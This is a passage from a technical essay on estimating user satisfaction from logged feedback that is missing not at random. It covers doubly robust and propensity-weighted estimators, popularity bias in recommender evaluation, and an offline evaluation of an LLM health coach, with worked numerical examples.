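An analyst could also skip the weights, train a model to predict every missing outcome, and average the predictions. That estimate varies little from sample to sample, but any systematic error in the model biases it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) combined weighting with prediction to evaluate policies from logged data, and *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) applied the combination to ratings.

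The derivation takes one step. The true average equals the average prediction plus the average prediction error. The analyst knows every prediction but can see the errors only where there is a rating, so inverse propensity scoring estimates the average error. With $\hat{d}_{ui}$ as the prediction and $\hat{p}_{ui}$ as the estimated propensity,

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\left[\hat{d}_{ui} + \frac{R_{ui}\,(d_{ui}-\hat{d}_{ui})}{\hat{p}_{ui}}\right].$$

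For example, an assistant might have 1,000 desktop users, of whom 80% are satisfied and 20% react with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 1,000 phone users, of whom 60% are satisfied and 5% react. On each type of device, satisfied and dissatisfied users react at the same rate. Overall, 70% of users are satisfied. The logs contain 160 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down from desktops, and 30 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down from phones, so the naive average is 190 out of 250, or 76%.

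| Predicted satisfaction (desktop, phone) | Assumed reaction rate (desktop, phone) | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60% (right) | 20%, 5% (right) | 70% |
| 76%, 76% (wrong) | 20%, 5% (right) | 70% |
| 80%, 60% (right) | 12.5%, 12.5% (wrong) | 70% |
| 76%, 76% (wrong) | 12.5%, 12.5% (wrong) | 76% |

In the second row, the model predicts 152 thumbs-up among the 200 desktop ratings and 38 among the 50 phone ratings. The logs contain 8 more for desktops and 8 fewer for phones. After weighting, these differences add 40 thumbs-up for desktop users and subtract 160 for phone users. The net loss of 120 out of 2,000 lowers the estimate from 76% to 70%. In the third row, the predictions match the ratings within each device, so the weights cannot distort the estimate.

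When both parts are wrong, their errors multiply. Kweon and Yu (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, give the size of the bias as

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{u,i}\left(1-\frac{p_{ui}}{\hat{p}_{ui}}\right)(d_{ui}-\hat{d}_{ui})\right|.$$

If the true propensity is 10% below the estimate and the predictions are 5 percentage points off, the bias is only half a percentage point. This is the best practical argument for the method, since the propensities and the predictions will always be a little wrong. Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes. But the formula still divides by $\hat{p}_{ui}$, and *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) shows that both the bias and the variance can grow without limit as an estimated propensity approaches zero.

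### When the propensity depends on the missing rating

Papers on these estimators often present them as solutions for ratings that are missing not at random. That is true of the formula, provided somebody supplies the right propensities. The usual way to get them is to train a model on recorded features to predict which pairs have a rating. Such a model can learn only $P(R = 1 \mid x)$, the average reaction rate among people who look alike in the record. Using that as the weight gives

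$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R\,Y}{P(R=1\mid x)}\,\Big|\,x\right] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R = 1, x],$$

which is the naive average within each group of similar users. The weights then correct for how many people in each group react, but not for which ones.

Policy A from the thumbs example is the simplest case. Without useful features, the fitted reaction rate is 8% for everyone, so reweighting returns the naive 44%. A doubly robust estimate doesn't help, because its prediction model also learns from the rated turns. The model predicts 44% for everyone, its average error on the ratings is zero, and the estimate stays at 44%. The method needs either the reaction rates or the predictions to be right, and here both are wrong. If the company knew the true reaction rates of 5% and 15%, the same formula would give 70%, even with the bad predictions.

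Schnabel and colleagues' general expression lets the propensity depend on recorded features, on unrecorded ones such as a friend's recommendation, and on the rating itself. Their logistic regression for Coat then assumes that ratings are missing at random, meaning that the unrecorded features and the rating don't affect the propensity once the model includes the recorded features and an offset for each user and item. Their Yahoo! method lets the propensity depend on the rating, but it requires a random sample of ratings.

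Saito and Nomura (2022) call this a contradiction in *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning*, because the method is meant to learn from biased ratings alone but performs well only when random ratings are used to set the weights. They trained the same kind of recommender with and without those random ratings. For the versions without them, they tried four ways of estimating propensities and kept the best on each dataset. The table gives mean squared errors on ratings of random items.

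| Training method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1.734 | 1.217 |
| Inverse propensity, biased ratings only | 1.732 | 1.204 |
| Doubly robust, biased ratings only | 1.745 | 1.211 |
| Inverse propensity, with 5% of the random ratings | 1.128 | 1.068 |
| Doubly robust, with 5% of the random ratings | 1.044 | 1.076 |
| Saito and Nomura's method, biased ratings only | 1.279 | 1.137 |

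On the Yahoo! data, nearly all the benefit of reweighting came from the random ratings. With other propensity estimators, the weighted versions did worse than using no weights, with errors of up to 1.87 for inverse propensity scoring and 1.91 for the doubly robust method.

The criticism is a little too strong for Coat. Schnabel and colleagues reduced the error on Coat by 9% without any random ratings, using features such as gender. The four estimators in Saito and Nomura's comparison rely mainly on who rated what, so they could miss that information. Gender also creates a problem that weighting cannot solve. As Saito and Nomura note, men in the Coat study did not rate women's coats and women did not rate men's, so some propensities are probably zero. The logistic regression will still assign those pairs a small positive propensity, and the analyst gets no warning that the data contain no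 information about them.

Lower error did not bring better recommendations either. On the Yahoo! data, the score for ranking random songs was 0.765 without weights and 0.745 with weights from random ratings. Saito's 2019 version of the work reports the opposite, with 0.772 without weights and 0.794 with them, so the effect on ranking is probably small and its sign is unclear. Marlin's correction likewise improved the predicted level of satisfaction with the same songs much more than it improved their ranking.

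### Later repairs

Saito and Nomura's own method does not use propensities. While one model learns to predict the known ratings, an adversarial model is trained to find alternative ratings that agree with the first model's on the rated pairs but differ as much as possible on pairs drawn at random. The first model is then adjusted to reduce that difference. The method doesn't need ratings for the random pairs, so it runs on ordinary logs. Saito's *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* calls correct propensity estimation "almost impossible". It uses two models to generate artificial ratings for unrated pairs and trains a third on them. Both methods produce a better recommender but don't estimate how satisfied people are with a given policy, so they are more useful to the team building the assistant than to the team deciding whether to launch it.

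Other researchers have tried to make the weights more stable. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) derives a version of the doubly robust estimator with lower variance. Li and colleagues self-normalize the doubly robust estimator and constrain the propensities so that the weighted average of the predicted errors on rated pairs equals their plain average over all pairs. This keeps the bias and variance bounded however small a propensity gets. Kweon and Yu argue that clipping doesn't fix the underlying problem, which is that propensity models tend to be overconfident and produce values that are too extreme. They adjust the models so that, for example, about 20% of the pairs with an estimated propensity of 20% have ratings.

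These improvements help when data are missing at random, but they can't detect whether the chance of observing a rating depends on the rating itself. Policy A's flat 8% is perfectly calibrated in Kweon and Yu's sense, since exactly 8% of users react, and it still gives 44%. *BPL* (2025) also reports that reweighting can hinder learning about items that users are likely to rate anyway, which may matter most in a live service.

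The recent paper *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* models the dependence directly. It gives each pair a hidden inclination to rate and a hidden level of satisfaction. Each is a function of recorded features plus random noise, and the two noise terms follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. If $\rho$ is zero, the ratings are missing at random. The model estimates $\rho$ along with its other parameters and corrects for it, without needing randomly collected ratings. For Policy A without features, the thumbs counts determine only two numbers, the share of users who react and the share of reactions that are positive. The model has three unknowns, so it can fit the counts perfectly with any $\rho$ strictly between −1 and 1. Features can narrow down $\rho$, but only if the assumed functions and the normal distribution are close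 to right.

The same paper describes a more cautious method, which it attributes to Ding and colleagues. The analyst assumes that the true odds of a rating differ from the estimated odds by at most some factor $\Gamma$, and works out the worst case instead of a single estimate. For policy A, the estimated odds come from the 8% rate. If $\Gamma$ is 2.1 and the user counts must still add up to 10,000, satisfaction could be anywhere from 23% to 71%. That range includes the true 70%, but a company would struggle to use it to choose between two assistants. The analyst also has to get $\Gamma$ from outside the logs.

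*PUID*, the newest of these papers (May 2026), also starts from the problem that propensities fitted on recorded features differ from the true ones when unrecorded factors affect both the rating and the decision to give it. Ten years after Schnabel and colleagues, researchers agree on the weighting formula but still dispute where the propensities should come from. For a chat assistant, one possible source is a *shadow variable*, something in the log that reflects satisfaction but doesn't itself affect whether the user clicks.

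## Popular items in recommender tests

Few recommender logs contain many star ratings. Most record clicks, plays or purchases, which researchers call *implicit feedback* because users leave it without setting out to review anything. If someone plays a song to the end, they probably like it. If they never play it, they may dislike it, or they may never have come across it. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, write this as a product. For user $u$ and item $i$,

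$$C_{ui} = E_{ui} \times L_{ui},$$

where $C_{ui}$ is 1 if the user clicked, $E_{ui}$ is 1 if the user saw the item, and $L_{ui}$ is 1 if the user likes it. The data they work with contain only $C_{ui}$, so a zero has two possible causes.

The usual hidden-data test for clicks counts how many of the items with hidden clicks appear near the top of a recommender's lists. According to *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), the standard practice is to treat every item without feedback in the test data as irrelevant. A recommender therefore gets plenty of credit for recommending items most people had already seen, and no credit for finding a song the user would love but has never heard.

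### Two items and 1,000 users

Suppose that 500 of a service's 1,000 users would like item A and 500 would like item B. Regardless of their tastes, 80% of users have seen A and 8% have seen B, and users click every item they see and like. The log then holds 400 clicks on A and 40 on B. Dividing each count by the share of users who have seen the item gives the true number of users who would like it, which is 500 for both.

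The table compares three policies that recommend one item to each user.

| Policy | Users satisfied | Matching clicks in the log | After dividing by exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Personalized, with B for people who like both | 750 | 240 | 750 |
| Personalized, with A for people who like both | 750 | 420 | 750 |

Measured by raw clicks, giving everyone A beats the first personalized policy 400 to 240, although it satisfies 250 fewer people. The second personalized policy beats giving everyone A, but by only 20 clicks when its lead should be 250. The only people who benefit from personalizing are those who like B but not A. The log contains 20 clicks from them and 200 from the equally large group that likes only A, so their satisfaction counts a tenth as much in the test.

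*Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results* (Tian, 2020) reports a simulation in which missing data sometimes led the usual test to rank a popularity-based recommender above a perfect personalized one.

Dividing by exposure works in this example because exposure was unrelated to taste, but real recommenders are designed to show items to people who will like them. Suppose the old system still showed B to 80 people but selected them well, and 72 of them liked it. Dividing the 72 logged clicks by 8% gives 900 fans, when there are only 500. B, which looked much less popular than A in the raw count, now looks much more popular.

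The right divisor is the exposure rate among B's fans, which is 72 out of 500, or 14.4%. Calculating that rate requires already knowing how many fans B has. The log would look the same if 900 users liked B and the system had picked its 80 viewers at random.

If the system chose its viewers using recorded information, such as their listening history, the company can solve this problem by dividing by each person's own exposure probability instead of the average. The formula used by Saito and colleagues allows this because it gives every user-item pair its own exposure probability. A company may have those probabilities in its serving records, but researchers who work from published lists of clicks usually don't, so they estimate exposure from the clicks.

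### Exposure estimated from click counts

In *Item popularity and recommendation accuracy* (2011), Steck assumed that the available data over-represent popular items and defined an accuracy measure that an analyst can shift gradually towards less popular ones. The measure is a weighted form of recall, the share of hidden clicks that a recommender places in its top few recommendations. If item $i$ has $n_i$ clicks, each hidden click on it counts for $n_i^{-\beta}$:

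$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{hidden clicks found}} n_i^{-\beta}}{\sum_{\text{all hidden clicks}} n_i^{-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary recall, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to obscure items. The weights are based on the assumption that the chance of observing a click is proportional to $n_i^{\beta}$. If that is right, the measure is nearly unbiased.

*Unbiased Offline Recommender Evaluation for Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the bias with an imaginary catalogue of five popular and seven obscure items. The log records 75% of the popular items that a user likes and 25% of the obscure ones. Three recommenders rank the catalogue, and each liked item scores more the higher it is ranked. Averaged over everything the user likes, the rankings score 0.463, 0.463 and 0.494. Averaged over the logged items only,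 they score 0.585, 0.340 and 0.390. The third ranking is the best over all liked items, but on the logged items it scores far below the first, which places popular items higher.

To correct real data, Yang and colleagues split the chance of a logged click into two steps. The system first presents an item with a probability proportional to $n_i^{\gamma}$. Users then interact with it at a rate proportional to $m_i$, the unknown number of people who would like it. The log has captured a fraction $n_i/m_i$ of those people, so

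$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{n_i}{m_i} \propto n_i^{\gamma}\, m_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_i \propto n_i^{(1-\gamma)/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat{p}_i \propto n_i^{(\gamma+1)/2}.$$

They estimated $\gamma$ by training four standard recommenders on each of three datasets and counting how often items of a given popularity reached users' top 50. The average $\gamma$ was 1.69 for articles scholars saved on the site citeulike, 1.87 for Amazon books and 2.67 for second-hand clothes on Tradesy. These figures describe what the newly trained recommenders would show, which may differ from what the sites had shown when people clicked.

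The values also have an odd consequence. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the exponent $(1-\gamma)/2$ is negative, so the model implies that the more clicks an item has, the fewer people like it. Applied to items A and B with their original 400 and 40 clicks, different exponents give these results:

| Exponent in the exposure estimate | Estimated fans of A for each fan of B |
|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 10 |
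| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.44 (from the average $\gamma$ for Amazon books) | 0.37 |
| 1.84 (from the average $\gamma$ for Tradesy) | 0.15 |

An exponent of 1 attributes every difference in clicks to exposure, so it would give the same answer for any two items. That answer is right for A and B only because they happen to have the same number of fans.

The correction lowered every recommender's score on all three datasets, and on Tradesy it reversed the order of two recommenders on one measure. Those datasets don't record what people truly like, so Yang and colleagues checked the correction on the LaunchCast songs. They counted four or five stars as liking a song and compared scores on songs that listeners had chosen with scores on random songs. The correction removed 26% to 38% of the error, depending on the recommender, the measure and the value of $\gamma$.

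That is a real improvement, but most of the error remains. The error kept falling as $\gamma$ increased to the largest value they tried, so we can't tell from this check which value is right. On one of the two measures, the uncorrected test's error was almost the same for all four recommenders (0.147 to 0.152), so it may still have ranked them fairly well. Yang and colleagues' method assumes that exposure is the same for every user, which they acknowledge is unlikely. That assumption failed when the old system showed B mainly to its fans.

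### When popularity is evidence of quality

Bestseller lists and music charts are useful to people, so a test that rewards popular items isn't necessarily wrong. Cañamares and Castells (2018) found in *Should I Follow the Crowd?* that whether popularity is a sound guide depends largely on how people discover things.

If the chance of discovering and rating an item depends only on whether a person would like it, ranking items by their number of positive ratings puts them in the right order. No policy that gives everyone the same list can do better, and a test on logged data gives the correct result. This is roughly true when people find songs through well-informed friends or a good search engine.

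If the chance depends only on the item, as when a label promotes one song to everybody, the test on logged data still favours the song with the most positive ratings. The average rating, meaning the share of raters who liked the song, is then a better guide. If neither condition holds, any outcome is possible.

One of their results applies to thumbs data. For the first case, it doesn't matter whether people rate what they like more or less often than what they dislike, as long as each rate is the same for every item. The warmer assistant in the earlier thumbs example broke that condition because its users reacted at different rates than the present assistant's users.

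Cañamares and Castells then collected data to see which case holds in practice. They drew about 1,000 tracks at random from the streaming service Deezer and assigned each to about 100 online workers, for about 100,000 judgements in all. The workers had to play each track and report whether they liked it and whether they had heard it before. The researchers used the second answer to imitate an ordinary log, giving the recommenders only the ratings of tracks that workers already knew. They could then score each recommender on both the imitation log and the full set of judgements.

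Recommending the tracks with the most positive ratings looked far better than picking at random on the imitation log, but did slightly worse than random on all the judgements. Recommending by average rating did somewhat better than popularity, though not well. The results also conflicted for personalized methods. Of two versions of a recommender that relies on listeners with similar tastes, the one that leans towards popular tracks did better on the imitation log and worse on the full judgements.

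The formulas suggest a reason popular tracks could do worse than random ones. A recommender normally skips songs a listener already knows, and most people who would like a popular song may already know it. Suppose half of all listeners would like a song, and 80% of those people already know it, compared with 20% of the others. Then only one in five of the listeners who don't know the song would like it.

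When the researchers reassigned the "heard before" answers so that they depended only on liking, popularity worked well and the two scores agreed. The experiment therefore supports the theory in both cases. It is less clear how often popularity fails this badly on real services. Random tracks from a large catalogue are probably mostly obscure, and a service whose listeners choose mainly among hits could give a different result.

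### Correcting too much

A user study in Steck's paper suggested that people appreciate at most a small tilt towards less popular items. This is a reason for caution about strong corrections, although people may favour titles they recognize for reasons other than how much they would enjoy them.

In *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025) object to using a power law to correct for popularity. Under a power law, doubling an item's clicks changes its weight by the same factor whether the clicks go from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. For an obscure song, the extra clicks may well mean that more people came across it. But nearly everyone has already heard of a hit, so a difference in clicks between two hits more likely reflects how many people like them. A correction that removes this difference discards information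 about quality.

Their alternative is equivalent to

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{(n_i+1)^{\beta}}{(n_i+1)^{\beta} + K^{\beta}},$$

where $K$ is a mid-range count at which the estimated propensity is about one half. For very popular items the propensity levels off near 1. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.5$, items with 10,000 and 20,000 clicks get weights of 1.32 and 1.22, a difference of 8%. A power law with the same exponent would put them 41% apart.

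Onishi and colleagues used these weights to adjust recommendations rather than to evaluate them. The number of different items in users' top-100 lists rose by more than 280% on a large MovieLens dataset and by about 150% on data from Netflix, with no loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy on ordinary logged data, which tend to favour popular items, so the true accuracy may have risen. But they chose $\beta$ to widen the range of items without noticeably reducing measured accuracy. A wider range also doesn't show that anyone liked the additional items.

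### Testing practice in 2025 and 2026

*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that tests on logged data are still the dominant method in recommender research, even though they don't account for exposure bias or the effect of recommendations on later behaviour. In *Bridging Offline-Online Evaluation with a Time-dependent and Popularity Bias-free Offline Metric*, Kasalický, Alves and Kordík warn that the usual tests often fail to predict how a recommender performs with live users.

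Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing different test data. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses only datasets with random exposure or complete feedback, because a random sample of ordinary clicks has the same popularity bias as the log it comes from. This works for comparing algorithms in a paper, but it doesn't help a company whose logs lack such data. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) therefore tries to adjust the test data. The analyst must correctly identify a source of bias, such as exposure or popularity, and the method then transforms the data so that they are missing at random with respect to that source.

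An easier fix is to change the other items in the test. In many tests, a recommender must pick the clicked item out of a random set of candidates. Most items in a catalogue are obscure, so a recommender can often succeed by picking the most popular candidate. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) cites a simulation by Ihemelandu and Ekstrand in which adding more popular items to the candidates appeared to reduce the bias. The paper also cautions that even complete and unbiased data may not capture long-term satisfaction.

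A company with a chat assistant couldn't estimate exposure from item counts, since almost every reply is unique. But kinds of reply do recur, so the problem with items A and B can still arise. Suppose the current assistant gives short summaries to most users and long worked examples to a few, mostly those who have asked for them before. Raw thumbs-up counts would undervalue a personalized assistant that gives worked examples to more of the people who want them. Dividing those counts by the average exposure rate would exaggerate how much everyone else wants them. The company would need the probability that each user got a worked example.

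## A health coach with seven users, evaluated from its logs

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) estimates the probability of each kind of reply from a working chat assistant and uses the results to compare a personalized policy with simpler ones. The study has only seven users, but it covers nearly every step a company would have to take.

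### The coach and its logs

The coach was a web application built on Qwen3-235B, a large language model from Alibaba. Users uploaded their sleep, activity and other data from Apple Health. The coach could run code on the data, search the web or send reminders by email. Seven students used it over several days and could give each reply one to five stars. The logs contain 23 sessions, 350 turns and 280 ratings.

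The students also filled in two questionnaires, one on health literacy and one on self-efficacy, which is confidence in their ability to handle difficulties. Ozolcer and Bae sorted the students into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each measure.

The evaluation described each reply only by its tool (none, search, code or email) and its style (concise or detailed), which gives eight possible actions. It compared four policies. The first never uses a tool. The second always uses one, choosing among search, code and email in the same proportions as the logged coach did in similar situations. The third decides by simple rules. The fourth, the personalized policy, follows the same rules but uses tools more or less readily depending on the user's health literacy.

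Each turn has up to three scores. *Satisfaction* is the star rating, expressed in standard deviations. The *tool score* is 1 if a tool worked, −1 if it failed and 0 if the coach didn't use one. A small *engagement score* rewards clear replies and penalizes slow ones. The *objective* is the sum of the tool and engagement scores, so it needs no rating from the user.

### An estimator with two weights

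For satisfaction, Ozolcer and Bae used a doubly robust estimator with a weight for each of the two selections. In the notation used earlier for assistants, with $T$ turns,

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\hat{q}(X_t,\pi) + \frac{R_t}{\hat{p}_t}\, w_t\,\big(F_t - \hat{q}(X_t,A_t)\big)\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi(A_t \mid X_t)}{\hat{\pi}_{\text{log}}(A_t \mid X_t)}.$$

Suppose that in 100 turns, users ask why they slept badly. The old coach ran code in 20 of them and used no tool in the other 80. The target policy would always run code. Users would give replies that use code 4.5 stars on average, but the prediction model's estimate is 4.

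The first term, $\hat{q}(X_t,\pi)$, is the predicted rating for what the target policy would do. It is 4 in all 100 turns, including the 80 in which the old coach did something else. The action weight $w_t$ is 1/0.2 = 5 when the old coach ran code and zero otherwise. If users rate 80% of replies, the rating weight $R_t/\hat{p}_t$ is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a rated turn and zero for an unrated one. Sixteen of the 20 code replies are then rated, and their ratings average half a star above the prediction. The correction is 16 × 5 × 1.25 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.5, so the estimate is 4.5 stars, which is the true value.

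This works only if the chance of a rating depends on recorded features and not on satisfaction itself. Suppose half of the code replies deserve five stars and half deserve four, and users rate 90% of the five-star replies and 70% of the four-star ones. The overall rate is still 80%, so the fitted weight is still 1.25. But the 16 ratings are now nine fives and seven fours, so the estimate rises to 4.56. Reweighting then only partly corrects the second selection, for the same reason it failed for policy A earlier.

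In 71% of pairs of one rated and one unrated turn, the study's rating model gave the rated turn the higher probability of being rated. Recorded features therefore help predict which turns users rate. We can't tell from this result whether satisfaction also affects rating.

Takahashi and colleagues' estimator for recommenders uses the same two weights but no prediction term. They prove that leaving out the second weight multiplies the estimate, on average, by the chance of observing a reward. If that chance is 30% for the fifth item in a list, the estimate for that position averages 30% of its true value. They also weight five categories instead of 500 individual items. The result is unbiased only if an item's category fully determines its expected reward, which they call "a considerably strong assumption".

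Both estimators assume that the missing value does not affect whether it is missing. For sequences of decisions, Wang and colleagues propose a weighted estimator that avoids this assumption when people drop out partway. Wei, Qu and Miao also avoid it in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026), by using later states as shadow variables. They tested their method on simulated data and hospital records of sepsis patients.

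### The four policies compared

The last column combines the three scores. For users with low health literacy, satisfaction has a weight of 0.6, and the tool and engagement scores have 0.2 each. For users with high literacy, the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, in the same order.

| Policy | Objective | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
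| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Personalized | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the highest weighted total, but the lowest objective and nearly the lowest satisfaction. The weights can produce this reversal because, for high-literacy users, a point of tool score counts two and a half times as much as a point of engagement. Ozolcer and Bae fixed the weights in advance, so they could not have picked them to favour a policy, but the ranking still depends on their view of what a good coach should do. On satisfaction alone, the four policies are practically equal, since the best and worst are 0.033 standard deviations apart.

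The interval for the personalized policy's total of 0.113 includes zero. More importantly, it overlaps heavily with the other three policies' intervals, so the study doesn't show that personalizing helped or hurt.

The table also omits the policy a company would care about most, the coach that produced the logs. If the researchers standardized the ratings against the logged average, that coach scores about zero, and all four alternatives would be roughly 0.6 standard deviations worse, or a little over half a star. It seems unlikely that four such different policies would all be that much worse by nearly the same amount, so I would sooner suspect a problem with the estimates than with the policies.

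### One group's estimated loss

The averages hide large differences between groups. The next table gives the estimated effect of always using a tool instead of never using one.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Change in objective | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

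Users with low literacy and high self-efficacy lose 1.436 standard deviations of satisfaction, or about 1.3 stars. Average satisfaction over all users differs by only 0.031 between the two policies, so checking only the average would miss this loss. Ozolcer and Bae recommend always reporting results by group, which is good advice even if these numbers are wrong.

The group estimates may well be wrong, because they have no intervals and, with seven people in four groups, at least one group is a single student. They are also hard to reconcile with the overall estimates. Three groups gain on the objective, yet the overall estimate is a loss of 0.099. If the overall figure were an average over turns, the one losing group would need at least 55% of the turns to produce that loss. Overall satisfaction would then fall by nearly a full standard deviation, not 0.031. The mismatch may arise because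 the objective's estimator is self-normalized. It divides by a different sum of weights for each policy, so in a small log the two policies' scores can reflect different mixes of users.

The intervals for the weighted totals are probably also too narrow. Ozolcer and Bae computed them by repeatedly resampling the 23 sessions, which treats sessions with the same student as unrelated. Resampling students would better reflect how the policy would do with other people, which is what a company wants to know. But seven students are too few for this to work well, because each student would be absent from about a third of the resamples.

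The action weights are uncertain too, because the researchers had to reconstruct the coach's probabilities from its behaviour. By a standard measure of calibration, the estimated tool probabilities were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true probability of running code is 20% and the estimate is 36%, the weight is 2.8 instead of 5. The coach also chose its tools after reading the user's full message, but the probability model used only a summary of the turn. Replies with tools averaged 4.02 stars and those without averaged 4.38, possibly because the coach used tools for harder requests. A company can avoid part of this problem by randomizing the choice of tool and logging the probabilities.

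The study's other correction is unusually easy because 80% of the possible ratings were given. Each missing rating must lie between one and five stars, so the overall average is known to within a range 0.8 stars wide. If the rating rate were 0.6%, as it was for thumbs clicks in Google's coding logs, the study would have had about two ratings and the range would be 3.98 stars wide, almost the whole scale.

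### Why the action leaves out the text

If the action were the full reply, its weight would be a product over *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If the new model gave each token of a 200-token logged reply a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight would be $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. If each probability were 5% lower, the weight would be about 0.00004. Small differences between models can therefore make an estimate depend on a handful of replies. With eight actions instead, at most one turn in the coach's logs reached the weight cap of 50.

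Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested reweighting of full replies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. They treated one Llama model as the logging policy and used its replies to evaluate four others. To see how much data the weights left them with, they calculated the *effective sample size*,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

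which equals the number of replies when all weights are the same. For the three policies that really differed from the logging policy, it was below 1%, or fewer than 50 replies. The fourth was a copy of the logging policy with a different random seed. All its weights should have been 1, but its effective sample was only 26%, apparently because the token probabilities were unreliable. Self-normalized weighting put pairs of policies in the right order 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

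Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample above 80%, but the ordering was still right only 47% of the time. No weighting can supply replies that the old model rarely wrote. For example, only 19% of its replies were typical of a larger Llama model. The reference scores came from GPT-5, not from people, but that doesn't affect the overlap problem. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for choosing among tools, which is how Ozolcer and Bae used it.

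An earlier approach limited the number of possible replies. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024), Bhargava, Jain and colleagues assumed that a model shows a person a few replies in order and the person ranks them. The person's preference depends on which replies appear but not on the order the model lists them in, so the weights can ignore that order. Seven replies can be listed in 5,040 orders but form only one set, so if the person sees all seven, every weight is 1. In a test with 500 prompts and seven replies to each, weighting by sets gave the smallest error when the lists had more than two replies. Every list in their data has a ranking, so their method corrects only for the system's choice of replies, not for missing feedback.

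### What a label misses

Reducing a reply to a label such as "concise, no tool" restores overlap, but the new assistant may write different text under the same label. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, call the resulting error the *deployment gap*. For labels $c$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_c \pi(c \mid X)\,\big(\bar{\mu}_{\text{new}}(X,c)-\bar{\mu}_{\text{log}}(X,c)\big)\Big],$$

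where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average satisfaction with the text that the new or logged system writes under that label. The gap should be small for Ozolcer and Bae's policies, which keep the same language model. It could be large for an assistant that gains a memory. Its concise replies might mention a user's knee injury, while the logged concise replies never did.

Schweisthal and colleagues remove the gap by having the old system write the text. The new policy picks a label, and the old system produces drafts until one fits. If 5% of the old system's drafts fit the label, this takes 20 drafts on average. In a simulator trained on real people's responses to film descriptions, the method raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. The gains are less clear in their test on news headlines, where labels learned from the data added 0.048 and random labels added 0.040. The method also can't evaluate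 text that the old system would never write, and producing such text may be the main point of personalizing.

Other researchers keep the text but share evidence between similar replies. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of prompt as the action. It weights each logged sentence by how likely the new and old policies are to produce a similar one, and uses these weights to learn which prompt suits which user.

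*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) doesn't need token probabilities because it compares replies by converting them into numerical vectors that place similar texts close together. The simplest version of the method matches each new reply to the nearest old reply that a person has rated, then weights each old reply by the share of new replies matched to it. The weighted ratings then correct the predictions of several small language models. When estimating how often GPT-4 wins comparisons on Chatbot Arena, the method had an average error of 4.9 percentage points, against 8.8 for a doubly robust estimator and 41.4 for importance weighting alone. Both of the other methods used estimated weights because the true token probabilities were unavailable.

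The method assumes that the predictions are wrong by similar amounts for similar replies. That may fail when a small change in wording matters, such as adding "not" to medical advice. Every comparison in the test had a human label, but in a company's logs, only the replies that users chose to rate would have one. Matching would then carry that selection bias into the evaluation of the new assistant.

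### Turns and whole conversations

Ozolcer and Bae evaluate each turn given the conversation that actually preceded it, and they "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". A coach that always used tools would change the later conversation. Its slower replies might make some users give up, and a useful chart might prompt others to ask more. Weighting whole conversations would account for this, but each conversation's weight is the product of its turns' weights and can become very large. If the old coach had a 50% chance of making each choice the new policy would certainly make, the weight after 15 turns would be 32,768.

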